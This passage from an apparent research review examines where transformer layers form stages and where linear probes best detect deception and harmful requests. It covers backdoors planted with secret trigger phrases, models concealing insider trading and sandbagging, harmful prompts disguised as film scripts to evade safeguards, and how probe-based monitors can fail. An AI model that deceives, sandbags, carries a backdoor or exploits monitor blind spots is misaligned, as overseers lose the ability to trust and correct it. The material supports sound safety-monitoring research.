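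*Logic Before Language* (2026) reports that similarity maps can look almost identical across training runs. The researchers trained each model on 10 billion tokens with three random seeds, and the CKA matrices had an average correlation above 0.99. But the runs weren't independent from the start, because they began from the same transformer blocks, which the researchers had already trained on formal derivations. A correlation over all pairs of layers also mostly reflects the general decline of similarity with distance, so it can stay high even when a boundary moves. For example, in the 32-layer stack without stages, CKA is i/j. If we add a boundary by lowering the score by 0.05 for every pair of layers on opposite sides of it, the matrix with the boundary at layer 16 and the matrix with it at layer 24 still have a correlation above 0.99.

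It is therefore reasonable to believe that early, middle and late layers differ in ways that new texts and, probably, new training runs reproduce.

### The number of stages depends on the method

There is much less support for a fixed number of stages. Goel and colleagues get different counts from their two measures of the same model, Qwen3-4B. They divide its entropy curve into three regimes (layers 0 to 6, 7 to 28 and 29 to 35), but their CKA map has two large compartments in the middle layers alone.

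Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) claim in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* that encoding, elaboration and output preparation are universal phases. They averaged each prompt's token vectors and looked for sharp drops in cosine similarity between neighbouring layers. They report the same three phases in the same order in GPT-2, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The structure disappeared when they shuffled the layers or gave the models random weights.

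Those controls don't rule out massive activations on the first token as the cause of the three phases. The 150 prompts were 5 to 15 tokens long, so a token with such an activation would dominate each average. Similarity would then drop at the layer where the activation appears and again where it fades, producing three phases. An untrained model wouldn't show this pattern, because massive activations develop during training. Repeating the analysis without the first token would help show whether the phases also occur in the rest of the text.

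*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) finds only one transition. The researchers made 156 untrained networks by filling the blocks of trained models with random numbers. They pooled activations from the second half of the layers and used them to draw a dividing line between the trained and untrained networks. The trained models crossed into what the paper calls the working phase at a median relative depth of 0.11 and stayed there at every later layer. The method would probably not detect a late boundary, such as a change between 70% and 90% of the depth, because the second half of the trained models helped to define the phase.

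The relative depth of a boundary can also change with model size. In Pythia, the early block from *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* is three layers long, which is 19% of the depth of the 16-layer model with 1 billion parameters but 9% of the depth of the 32-layer model with 6.9 billion. The blocks recur within this family, but a rule that places the boundary at a fixed relative depth would be wrong for some of its models.

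None of this evidence points to a fixed number of stages for language models in general. Depending on the measurement, one, two or several boundaries can be a fair summary.

### The same models in different studies

If a boundary is a precise property of a model, different teams should find it at about the same layer. The table compares the few cases in which teams studied the same model or close relatives. Lombardo and colleagues tracked information about the next token. They plot each model's boundaries but list only averages over eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models, so the table gives the averages. Haim and McNamee reported a single switch between two phases.

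| Model | Study and signal | Earlier boundary | Later boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Eight-model study, combined | 31% | 72% |
| Llama-2-7B | Eight-model study, CKA alone | 19% | 59% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, CKA | Fastest change at 25–44% | None; little change after 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Eight-model study, combined | 25% | 86% |
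| Qwen2.5-7B | Eight-model study, CKA alone | 11% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Haim and McNamee, edited activations | None | About 67% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Eight-model study, combined | 8% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Eight-model study, CKA alone | 8% | 83% |
| Eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models | Lombardo and colleagues, next-token information | 20% on average | 79% on average |

For Llama-2-7B, the eight-model study's attention signal puts the earlier boundary at layer 10, within the range of layers 8 to 14 that the other team found with CKA. The eight-model study's own CKA signal peaks at layers 6 and 19, both outside that range. The two teams used different texts, and one averaged the tokens while the other kept only the last. One also used the chat version of the model, so fine-tuning could account for part of the difference. The studies disagree more about the later boundary, because layers 19 and 23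 both lie where the other team saw hardly any change.

The combined boundaries for Qwen2.5-7B are close to Lombardo and colleagues' averages, but those for Qwen2.5-14B are not. The two studies' results also differ on how the stages grow in deeper models. Lombardo and colleagues' last phase has a fixed length in Qwen2.5, but the eight-model study's last segment has 4 layers in the 7B model and 20 in the 14B model.

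With the CKA signal, the later boundary falls at 82% and 83% of the depth in the two Qwen2.5 models, close to the average of 79% from a quite different measure. This agreement makes a distinct final stage in Qwen2.5 plausible. The result doesn't carry over to the Llama models, where the later CKA boundary falls anywhere from 18% to 96% of the depth.

Current methods don't locate boundaries to within a layer or two, except perhaps for the sharpest transitions. In Llama-2-7B, a developer placing a probe just after the first boundary could justify any layer from 7 to 15, depending on which of these analyses they trusted. The published resampling interval would widen that range to layers 3 through 25.

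## Experiments that alter layers on either side of a boundary

A boundary whose position is uncertain by several layers could still be useful if the layers on either side of it have different functions. Researchers test this by deleting, swapping, replacing or freezing layers and seeing what changes. If a boundary found by measuring similarity between layers also marks a change in function, two layers on the same side should be more interchangeable than two layers equally far apart on opposite sides.

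### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, altered every layer of four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. They deleted a layer by letting the residual stream skip it, and swapped two neighbouring layers by running the later one first. They then compared the altered model's next-token predictions with the original's on a million tokens of varied text.

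The models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy on the top prediction without retraining. Changes to the first and last layers did the most damage. Deleting or moving the first layer ruined every model, spreading its predictions thinly over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers did similar harm in some models, though GPT-2 mostly kept its predictions. Among the middle layers, swapping two neighbours did less harm than deleting one layer, so the exact order of those layers matters little. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had reported even less damage, finding that only the first layer was crucial and that deleting any other barely affected perplexity.

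Some of this pattern would appear in a model without stages. In the idealised stack, where every layer adds an update of the same size, deleting layer 2 removes half the variance of layer 3's input, while deleting layer 20 removes only a twentieth of the variance of layer 21's. Damage should therefore fall smoothly with depth. This doesn't explain why damage rises again at the end, but that may be because few layers remain to correct an error there. Lad and colleagues cite evidence that later layers can correct errors made by earlier ones.

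### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues also computed CKA on the last token of each text and found blocks of similar layers in several models. They used these blocks, the deletion results and other measurements to divide the layers into four stages.

The early layers assemble words and names from separate tokens, a stage called detokenization. Attention heads in these layers attend mostly to nearby tokens. In Pythia 2.8B, one early head moves information from the first tokens of a long word, such as "refurbishments", to its last token.

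The next stage is feature engineering, in which the model builds up the meaning of the text. A probe for whether a word has the same sense in two sentences was most accurate near the middle of the models, though it stayed below 65%, where guessing gives 50%. Applying the model's final readout to the residual stream at that depth still gave a very uncertain prediction. The models therefore seemed to hold information about meaning that they had not yet used to predict the next token.

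Prediction ensembling starts around the midpoint. The readout becomes steadily more certain from there on, and "prediction neurons" begin to appear. These are MLP neurons that each make a particular set of tokens more likely.

In the last layers, a stage called residual sharpening removes unlikely candidates for the next token. Neurons that make particular tokens less likely come to outnumber the prediction neurons. Lad and colleagues tested this stage by running blocks of five layers twice. Repeating a block from the second half of a model made its final predictions more certain than the original model's, and had more effect than repeating an earlier block.

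The deletions and swaps support fewer than four stages. They distinguish the first layer from the rest, and the last few layers less clearly, but feature engineering and prediction ensembling both lie largely in the middle layers, where altering one layer has little effect.

An appendix on GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B gives better evidence for a change at the midpoint. It compares what swapped layers write to the residual stream with what the unaltered layers write. In the region assigned to feature engineering, an MLP moved one place earlier wrote an update closer to that of the layer it replaced than to its own usual update. This resemblance dropped sharply about halfway through the model. After that, a moved MLP wrote much the same update as it did in its original position, which had little in common with that of the layer it replaced. The attention results were less consistent, since later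 attention layers became more alike in GPT-2 and less alike in Pythia.

This is evidence that MLPs work differently in the two halves of these models, but it doesn't show that the change happens at the edge of a CKA block. Lad and colleagues say that the boundaries are approximate and that several stages may overlap in one layer.

### Similarity and the damage from removing a layer

If sharp changes in similarity marked the layers that matter most, removing the layer that changes the residual stream most would do the most damage. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues tested this in Pythia, Mistral and OLMo in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026). They scored each layer as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the vectors entering and leaving it, averaged over tokens. They then removed the layer and measured how much accuracy the model lost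 on each of ten datasets. They left out the first two and last two layers because these are obviously important, and including them would have made the score look better than it is.

The correlation between the score and the damage was 0.46 in Pythia, 0.23 in Mistral and 0.15 in OLMo, so the score accounted for about 21%, 5% and 2% of the variation in damage. The score gave a layer the wrong rank 93.8% of the time, barely better than the 96.4% expected from ranking 28 layers at random. The error rate is high partly because only an exact match counts as correct. Hinostroza and colleagues class 53.6% of the ranks as substantially wrong.

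Layer 16 of OLMo is the clearest failure. It barely changes the residual stream's direction, yet removing it cut the model's accuracy by 66% on average, and to chance level on one set of science questions. The researchers attribute this to a snowball effect, in which later layers amplify a small change. They also prove that, for any dataset of distinct texts, one can build a transformer that answers everything correctly but gets everything wrong when its lowest-scoring layer is removed, even if that layer's score is arbitrarily close to zero. The construction relies on the snowball effect and on other layers making large changes in directions that don't affect the answer.

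OLMo's layer 16 is also an exception to the robust middle layers that Lad and colleagues found. A layer's importance also depends on the task. Removing layer 14 reduced OLMo's accuracy by about 41% on a maths dataset but by about 1% on a coding dataset, even though the cosine scores were similar across datasets. A map of stages based on how much each layer changes the residual stream would not show this difference.

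These results concern the change made by one layer at a time. A full similarity matrix compares each layer with all the others and could still group layers that perform the same function.

### Replacing layers within and between blocks

Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, used transformers that process images to test whether such groups have a shared function. For every pair of layers, they computed the cosine similarity between each token's vectors at the two layers. They then divided the layers using max-cut, a method for finding blocks whose layers resemble one another and differ from those in other blocks. In its usual form, max-cut adds up 1 minus the similarity for every pair of layers that a boundary separates, and dynamic programming finds the boundaries with the largest total.

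Because the researcher chooses the number of blocks, max-cut would return boundaries even for the idealised stack without stages. Jacobs and colleagues therefore needed evidence from outside the similarity matrix. In DINOv2-B, a widely used image model, they replaced one layer with another. The model kept its accuracy when both layers came from the same block, but accuracy collapsed when they came from different blocks. This is the most direct evidence that blocks in a similarity map can correspond to functional blocks.

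Distance may explain part of this result, because layers in the same block are closer together. If 12 layers form three equal blocks, two layers from the same block are on average 1.7 layers apart, and two from different blocks are 5.3 apart. A layer might work badly in a distant position whether or not it crosses a boundary. A fair comparison would use pairs of layers at equal distances, some within a block and some across an edge. Lad and colleagues come close to this for language models, since they swap only neighbouring layers. These swaps did little harm throughout the middle of the model, including at the midpoint, where the researchers place a change of stage. Either that change is gradual or it doesn't prevent neighbouring layers from being swapped.

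Jacobs and colleagues also built copies of image transformers in which each block consists of a single layer applied several times. They trained each copy to reproduce the original's activations at every depth, not only its final output. A copy with two repeated layers nearly matched the accuracy of a classifier that scored 90.7% on small images.

They then compared the max-cut boundaries with 10 random partitions. Max-cut often gave an accuracy more than one standard deviation above the random average. This is modest support, because about one random partition in six would do as well if accuracies were normally distributed. A standard transformer of this size has 12 layers, so it can be split into two consecutive runs in only 11 ways. Testing all 11 would have shown where the max-cut boundary ranks.

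The results for DINOv2 look more impressive but are weaker evidence about boundaries. On ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, the copy reached 81.2% accuracy with two repeated layers and 83.0% with three, compared with 84.5% for the original. This shows that a few layers, applied repeatedly, can come close to the accuracy of 12 on this test, but not that the chosen boundaries were better than others. The copies did worse at labelling every part of an image, where the one with three repeated layers scored 43.0 and the original scored 47.5.

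A successful copy isn't evidence of learned stages either, because Jacobs and colleagues found that untrained transformers were easier to copy than trained ones. They also found that randomly skipping layers during training made a network's layers more alike and the network easier to copy. The strength of the blocks therefore depends partly on how the network was trained.

### Rapid changes in CKA and fine-tuning

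*Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* tests a different prediction in language models, which is that fine-tuning has most effect where activations change fastest. The researchers gave each layer the average of its CKA with the two layers on either side:

aₗ = [CKA(ℓ, ℓ−2) + CKA(ℓ, ℓ−1) + CKA(ℓ, ℓ+1) + CKA(ℓ, ℓ+2)] / 4

A low value means that the activations change quickly around layer ℓ. Next, they fine-tuned the model on a dataset, restored five consecutive layers to their weights from before fine-tuning, and measured the loss on test data. If the loss rose a lot, the fine-tuned model depended on what those layers had learned. They repeated this for every group of five consecutive layers, except for a few positions at each end.

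The same layers tended to matter whichever dataset the researchers used for fine-tuning. In five chat models, the average rank correlation between datasets ranged from 0.61 to 0.87. Low average CKA also predicted which layers mattered. Across the five models and five datasets, the correlation between aₗ and the loss was negative in all 25 cases and between −0.70 and −0.97 in 22 of them. In the base version of Llama-2-7B, which has had no chat training, this correlation ranged only from −0.31 to 0.15.

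The 25 correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Neighbouring runs share four of their five layers, so both curves are smooth, and smooth curves often correlate strongly by chance. A 32-layer model contains only six non-overlapping runs of five layers. With runs of three layers, the correlation in Llama-2-7B-Chat weakened from about −0.84 to −0.70 on one dataset and −0.64 on another. Because the curves barely change between datasets, the 25 cases are closer to five independent results. All five are in the same direction, however, so the relationship is probably real in chat models.

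The base model's result makes it hard to attribute the relationship to the architecture. Chat training may have mainly changed certain layers, making activations change faster there, and later fine-tuning may then alter the same layers again. Phang and colleagues' encoders are a partial precedent, since they showed clusters only after fine-tuning. If this explanation is right, a dip in CKA may partly reflect earlier training rather than a boundary between two stages of processing.

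The researchers also used average CKA to choose which layers to freeze, so that training couldn't change them. They fine-tuned three chat models on 107 harmful instructions. Half came with a secret trigger phrase and a harmful answer, and the rest had no trigger and a safe answer. This plants a backdoor, so the model behaves well until someone uses the phrase. The table shows how often GPT-4 gave a triggered response the worst harmfulness score.

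| Model | Nothing frozen | Five slowest-changing layers frozen | Five fastest-changing layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 35.0% | 17.7% | 9.0% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 22.0% | 12.7% | 2.2% |
| Phi-3-mini | 74.3% | 51.7% | 42.7% |
| Phi-3-mini, different trigger | 67.7% | 46.7% | 16.3% |

The paper reports that freezing the fastest-changing layers cuts the attack's success by up to 40% compared with freezing nothing. But freezing the five slowest-changing layers achieved between 41% and 72% of the same reduction. Freezing the fastest-changing layers instead lowered the attack's success by a further 9 to 10 percentage points in three of the four tests and by 30 in the other.

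That difference may reflect the layers' general depth rather than a precise boundary. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the fastest change is between layers 8 and 14, with very little after layer 15, so the experiment probably compares middle layers with late ones. Freezing five random middle layers would show whether the CKA scores add anything to simply choosing middle layers. The same control is missing from a related test, in which training only the five fastest-changing layers reduced the loss faster than training only the five slowest-changing ones.

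One smaller experiment compares the region of rapid change with the layers on both sides of it. When the researchers removed the three largest principal components of the activations at layer 12 of Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model in their examples explained and assessed every option of a multiple-choice question instead of just answering. Doing the same at layer 6 or layer 20 had no such effect. This suggests that something distinctive happens around layer 12, but it doesn't show that the model does one job before that region and another after it, because the results at layers 6 and 20 were alike.

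For monitoring, the fine-tuning results are mainly useful for predicting which probes will need retraining. If fine-tuning acts mostly through layers 8 to 14, a probe at or after those layers is more likely to need it than a probe before them.

### Moving layers from one model to another

Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, compared two ways of using CKA to choose layers. They used six sets of Ministral, Qwen and Llama models, each with a base model, an instruction-tuned version and a version trained to reason, all with the same architecture. They copied a run of layers from the reasoning model into the instruction-tuned one, which they call grafting, and tested the result on maths problems without further training.

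They chose the layers by a method that neuroscientists use to arrange brain regions along an axis:

1. Record activations at 11 points inside every layer of the base and reasoning models, and compute CKA between every pair of points in each model.
2. Keep the largest 10% of the scores in each row of the matrix, and link points whose rows are similar.
3. Find the main axis along which the linked points vary. Each point's position on this axis is its gradient coordinate.
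4. Align the two models' coordinates, average them within each layer, and measure how far each layer has moved between the base model and the reasoning model.
5. Take the longest run of layers in which this movement, after smoothing, is at least 70% of its maximum.

The chosen runs covered 15% to 35% of the layers. Grafting them raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 percentage points on the 87 problems used to choose the layers. Accuracy rose by 4.2 points on AIME 2024 and 5.1 points on AIME 2025, two sets of harder competition problems.

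For comparison, Lee and colleagues placed grafts of the same width where CKA scores differed most between the base and reasoning models. They measured how much each point's row of CKA scores differed between the two models, averaged the differences within each layer, and centred the graft on the layer with the highest average. The grafts chosen by gradient did better in all 18 combinations of six models and three tests.

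The score of 18 to 0 overstates the evidence, because each model has only one pair of grafts, tested three times. If the two methods were equally good, one of them would win in all six models about once in 32 experiments. Some of the wins are also weak evidence. For example, the Llama model solved 0.8% of the AIME 2025 problems without a graft and 1.7% with the graft chosen by the gradient method. The gradient method also set the width of both grafts, so the experiment didn't test the CKA peaks with a width chosen to suit them. The result is still good evidence that the height of a CKA peak is a poor guide to which layers to transfer.

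The peak and gradient methods start from the same CKA matrices, which evidently contained useful information about where to graft that the peaks did not identify. The peak method's failure is therefore not evidence against similarity analysis as such. The peak method adds up every change in a layer's similarities to the rest of the model. The gradient method discards the weaker similarities and keeps only movement along the main axis, so it ignores many changes that leave the overall arrangement intact.

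A peak in this comparison is a layer whose similarities changed when the model learned to reason. That layer need not be at a boundary between stages in either model, so the comparison also doesn't directly test such boundaries.

The gradient method has its own stability problem, because the layers it chose depended heavily on the texts. When Lee and colleagues replaced the original maths problems with Wikipedia passages, the method chose entirely different layers in three of the six models. With AIME 2025 problems, it did so in all six. The average-CKA curves in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* were far more consistent across datasets. However, those curves describe a single model, whereas the gradient method measures the difference between two models, which is smaller and probably easier to disturb.

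A further experiment shows why it is hard to say where in a model an ability lies. Lee and colleagues' method selected layers 13 to 18 of a Llama model specialised in medicine. Copying these layers into the model's general-purpose parent raised the parent's score on medical exam questions from 63.2% to 69.6%. If the medical ability lay mainly in those layers, replacing them with the parent's versions should have lowered the medical model's score, but it went from 73.0% to 73.8%, a change small enough to be chance.

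### Needing a layer and reading from it

A layer can be essential to a model's behaviour without being a good place for a probe. Suppose layer 12 writes a signal that marks an answer as deceptive, and no later layer removes it. A probe at layer 25 can read that signal from the residual stream. Deleting layer 20 might ruin the model's answers but leave the signal intact, while deleting layer 12 might remove the signal but leave most answers unchanged.

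Lad and colleagues' word-sense probe did best near the middle of the models, where deleting any one layer usually did little damage. A developer who placed a probe at the layer whose deletion did the most damage would have chosen the first layer, where the model has barely begun to process the text.

Jacobs and colleagues could replace one layer with another from the same block and keep the model's accuracy. But accuracy depends on the large features that the rest of the network uses, so a faint deception signal could disappear in the exchange without affecting accuracy. Testing this would only require running a probe on the altered model as well as measuring its accuracy.

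None of these experiments measured how altering layers affects a probe for deception or harmful intent. To measure this, researchers could delete layers one at a time on both sides of a proposed boundary, retrain a deception probe at a fixed later layer, and record the change in AUROC. Without retraining, the probe might fail only because the deletion had shifted the activations. A large drop would identify a layer that helps produce the signal, but the best layer for reading it could still be many layers later.

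## Where probes for deception and harmful intent read best

In most published layer sweeps, probes for deception and harmful requests score about the same across a wide band of middle layers. After the first few layers, the choice of layer usually matters less than the examples used to train and test the probe.

### Plateaus on familiar data

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* reports near-perfect deception scores from layer 11 to layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B on a very clean task. The researchers presented each of 306 true facts twice as the model's answer, once after a system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) that called the assistant honest and once after one that called it deceptive. They cut the last five words of each fact, so that it could still end truthfully or falsely, and averaged the activations over the remaining words.

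Layers 12 and 13 both had perfect scores, and the researchers chose the earlier one under their selection rule. Each round of cross-validation tested about 49 honest and 49 deceptive texts, or about 2,400 honest-deceptive pairs, so the gap between 0.996 and a perfect score is roughly ten pairs.

The researchers infer that more complex behaviours are read best at later layers, because the same procedure chose layer 19 for sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's false belief) and layer 20 for recognising high-stakes situations. But both layers are on the deception plateau, where scores are nearly tied. If the rule had taken the latest layer that scored at least 0.996, it would have chosen layer 20 for deception, and the pattern would have disappeared. A single layer could have been used to probe for all three behaviours with almost no drop in the deception score.

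Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, trained probes on similar pairs in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They used layer 22 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, a relative depth of 27.5%. They chose this layer from a sweep on role-playing scenarios, according to *Two Kinds of Deception, Two Kinds of Signal*, an undated blog post that repeats their method on a smaller model. The choice of layer made little difference on most of their tests, except Insider Trading Confirmation, in which a model conceals that it traded on a tip. Scores on that test fell sharply after layer 29.

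Layer 29 is 36% of the way through the larger model. The layer chosen for Llama-3.1-8B is 37.5% of the way through, which corresponds to layer 30 in the larger model. A developer who copied that relative depth to the larger model would have put the probe just past the drop.

Natarajan and colleagues measured how much the layer matters compared with other choices. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the instruction pair, the facts, the tokens and the layer (20, 25 or 31 of 42). The layer accounted for 2.7% of the variation in AUROC. In Llama-3.3-70B it accounted for 5.8%, compared with 71% for the instruction pair. The Gemma result is good evidence that the exact layer matters little between about half and three quarters of that model's depth. The layer's share would probably have been larger if they had included the first few layers.

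### What a score at layer 0 means

At layer 0, a token's vector depends almost entirely on the token itself, because attention has brought in little or no information from the rest of the text. A probe that does well there is therefore detecting which words appear. It may still be useful, but its score doesn't show whether the model has represented deception.

*Rift* (2026) may be a case of this. It trained a probe on honest and lying answers about geography in Qwen2.5-1.5B and tested it on answers about science. AUROC was at least 0.965 at every layer. The paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the surface structure of the lying answers, which followed a template. Testing on science doesn't check for this, because the template stays the same.

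The differences between layers in that sweep are also tiny. The test used 12 facts per subject. If each fact had one honest and one lying answer, there were 144 ways to pair an honest answer with a lying one, and the probe ranked only five of those pairs wrongly at the last layer, where it did worst. The paper suggests that the last layer scores lower because it specialises in predicting the next token, but five pairs are weak evidence for that.

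A score near 0.5 at layer 0 can also mislead. *Two Kinds of Deception, Two Kinds of Signal* reports a sweep of all 32 layers of Qwen 3.5-4B using honest and deceptive instruction pairs. AUROC was at chance at layer 0, 0.902 at layer 1 and 0.996 at layer 2, and stayed at 1.000 from layer 11 to layer 31. In such pairs the answer has the same words under either instruction, so a probe that reads only those words must score 0.5. The rapid rise after layer 0 shows that the probe needs little processing to separate the pairs. One or two layers of attention may be enough to carry some trace of the instruction into the answer, long before the model has done any computation specific to deception.

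The blog post also describes a sweep for another kind of deception, in which the model conceals that it traded on a tip. The probe scored between 0.79 and 0.83 from layer 0 to layer 19 and between 0.72 and 0.74 from layer 20 to layer 23. Computer crashes prevented a test of the last eight layers. The author concludes that stating a falsehood and withholding the truth are separate mechanisms, because the curve for falsehoods climbs while the one for concealment is flat.

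A simpler explanation for the difference in the early layers is the wording of the data. The model wrote its own answers about the trade, so honest and deceptive answers differed in wording, and a probe could tell many of them apart at layer 0. The instruction pairs removed that difference in wording. The two curves would then start at different heights even if the model handled both kinds of deception the same way.

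One control is a classifier that sees only the words, which provides a baseline for measuring how much the activations add at each layer. The other is a test set in which the honest and deceptive answers are identical. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* uses such a set, called AI Liar. In one example, a salesperson gives the same assurance about a T-shirt under two system prompts, one that makes it true and one that makes it false. The best probe scored 0.992 on the set's 54 examples. The wording of the answers can't explain this score, but the probe could still be picking up traces of the words that differ between the prompts.

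### Transfer to new kinds of deception

The same probes did much worse on 742 role-playing examples, in which a character has a reason to lie and the honest and deceptive answers differ. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.706 and caught only 7.8% of the lies at a 1% false-alarm rate. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe scored 0.964 on the same kind of scenario in the 70-billion-parameter model. Model size may explain much of the gap, as the researchers suggest. But if Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did choose their layer using role-playing data, their score is probably somewhat inflated.

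A probe may transfer poorly because the layer lacks the relevant information or because the probe learned the wrong direction in that layer. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) distinguished between these explanations. They trained a probe on role-playing lies at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on three other datasets, two about insider trading and one about sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on the insider-trading sets and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained on the new data at the same layer scored 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869, so the layer did contain the relevant information.

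Yoo and Skapars then showed that role-playing data could produce a much better probe at that layer. They split the activations into principal components and searched for a small set that would help a probe trained on role-playing transfer well. With 8 to 15 components, AUROC rose by 0.22 on the harder insider-trading set and by 0.23 on sandbagging. The search used labelled examples from the new sets, which a developer facing an unknown kind of deception wouldn't have. When a language model instead chose the components without labels, using descriptions of what they seemed to encode, the two scores rose to 0.881 and 0.662.

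Natarajan and colleagues found a similar gap at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. A probe trained with a standard instruction pair averaged 0.689 across ten deception datasets, with scores ranging from 0.374 to 0.984. Probes trained on each dataset's own examples scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The signal could hardly have been clearer at another layer, so the difficulty was learning a direction that works on deception the developer hasn't seen.

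Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested whether the best depth for transfer depends on the kind of lie. They trained probes on separate examples of deception at two depths in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The table shows AUROC for a linear probe. The last two columns are for probes trained on half of each test set and tested on the other half.

| What the model lies about | Transfer, 20% depth | Transfer, 66% depth | Trained on the test set, 20% | Trained on the test set, 66% |
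|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, such as whether it is human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a multiple-choice question on a hazardous topic | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the deeper layer suits the first two kinds of lie and the shallower one suits lies told under pressure from a harmful request. In the third row, the deeper probe's score of 0.31 means that it ranked the deceptive answer below the honest one in 69% of pairings. Reversing its output would give 0.69, which is better than the 0.64 at the shallower layer. This row is therefore weaker support for their conclusion than it looks, because depth changed the direction of the probe's ranking more than its ability to separate honest from deceptive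 answers.

A developer with no labelled examples wouldn't know to reverse the score, so the shallower layer would still have been the safer choice for that test. But the probes in the last two columns did at least as well at 66% depth as at 20% on all four tests, so their results don't suggest that the deeper layer loses information. This comparison is indirect, because those probes read the model's activations after a follow-up question about deception instead of during the answer. Moustafa and colleagues tested no depths in between and did no significance tests.

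The best training data also changed with depth. For the multiple-choice lies, training on fabrications worked best at 20% depth and training on omissions worked best at 66%, so a layer sweep with one training set can't find the best layer for another.

A probe can also detect the scenario instead of the lie. *Two Kinds of Deception, Two Kinds of Signal* tested the instruction-pair probe on insider trading. The probe separated insider-trading texts from ordinary instructions with an AUROC of 0.993, but its AUROC for separating honest answers from deceptive ones within the scenario was 0.458. Researchers need both comparisons, because a monitor that raises an alarm at every conversation about insider trading would score very well on the first.

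### Harmful requests

Sweeps for harmful requests can be equally flat, even on much larger datasets. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) trained probes on WildGuardMix, which has 86,800 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts. Many of the harmful prompts are worded to evade safeguards. The table gives F1 scores, as percentages, for their linear probes in Llama-3.1-8B. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts that a probe catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

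| Layer | Relative depth | F1, validation data | F1, test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% | 96.04 | 85.23 |
| 12 | 38% | 96.35 | 84.84 |
| 16 | 50% | 96.14 | 84.10 |
| 20 | 63% | 95.75 | 83.17 |
| 24 | 75% | 95.24 | 83.94 |

At layer 30, F1 on the validation data was 94.91, so scores from layer 10 to layer 30 varied by only 1.4 points, with the middle layers slightly ahead. F1 was 11 to 13 points lower on the test data at every layer. Layer 12 was best on the validation data and layer 10 on the test data, where layer 12 scored 0.4 points lower. That difference is less than the sampling error of roughly one point that 1,700 prompts would give. In the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, layer 12 was best on both validation and test data.

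Other datasets caused much larger losses. Oldfield and colleagues trained a linear probe on WildGuardMix at layer 40 of Gemma-3-27B and tested it on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations. It caught 79% of the prompts labelled toxic, but only 33% of its alarms were correct. They attribute this mainly to different labelling rules, which a layer sweep can't reconcile. Some prompts labelled acceptable in ToxicChat would break WildGuardMix's rules.

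*Truth Lies Deep* (Rahman, 2026) trained probes on openly harmful prompts and tested them on 100 prompts that disguised a harmful request as something innocent, such as a film script. In Phi-3-mini, which has 32 layers, probes detected more than 60% of the disguised prompts up to layer 10. Detection fell steeply between layers 10 and 12 and was near zero by the end of the network. Rahman calls the depth where detection drops the "Intent Horizon" and argues that the innocent story suppresses the harm signal from there on.

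The drop is large, but two things cast doubt on this explanation. Rahman counts how many prompts pass a fixed threshold and gives no false-alarm rate. If every disguised request scored 0.4 and every harmless story scored 0.1, none would pass a threshold of 0.5, yet the probe would separate them perfectly. The drop could therefore come from a shift in all the scores. Detection was also high at layer 0, where a probe can read little except words. Rahman chose prompts without the obvious trigger words from the training data, but other words could still reveal the topic.

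Rahman also did not train a late-layer probe on disguised prompts, which would show whether the information had really gone. Oldfield and colleagues' results suggest that it may survive, since their training data included disguised requests and their probes still worked at layer 30 of a different model. Rahman's paper is also inconsistent about the depth of the horizon. Its summary gives 15% to 20% of the layers, but layers 10 to 12 are at 31% to 38%.

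Average scores can hide differences between layers if most examples are easy enough for any reasonable layer to get right. In *D²-Monitor*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied harmful prompts in diffusion language models. They marked an example as hesitant if the probe's score came close to its threshold during any of the model's passes over the text. F1 was 10 to 14 points lower on these examples than on the rest. Comparing layers on the hesitant examples alone would be a harder test than comparing them on the whole set.

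### Intent is readable before the answer is settled

Li and Harris (2026), in *SafeDepth*, probed the last token of the prompt in a version of Llama-3-8B that skips some layers to save computation. By layer 16 of 32, a probe separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.946.

For 62 of 200 harmful prompts, the probe scored the prompt as harmful at layer 20, but the model still gave a harmful answer. Li and Harris found that later layers could affect whether the model refused, even when the request could already be identified as harmful from earlier layers.

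A monitor would be most useful in these cases, because the model's own refusal has failed. They also show that a developer shouldn't choose the monitor's layer by finding where refusal is decided. A probe trained to predict refusals would have learned to treat those 62 prompts as safe. However, Li and Harris don't say how many harmless prompts would pass the same threshold at layer 20, so it's unclear how many of the 62 a usable monitor would catch.

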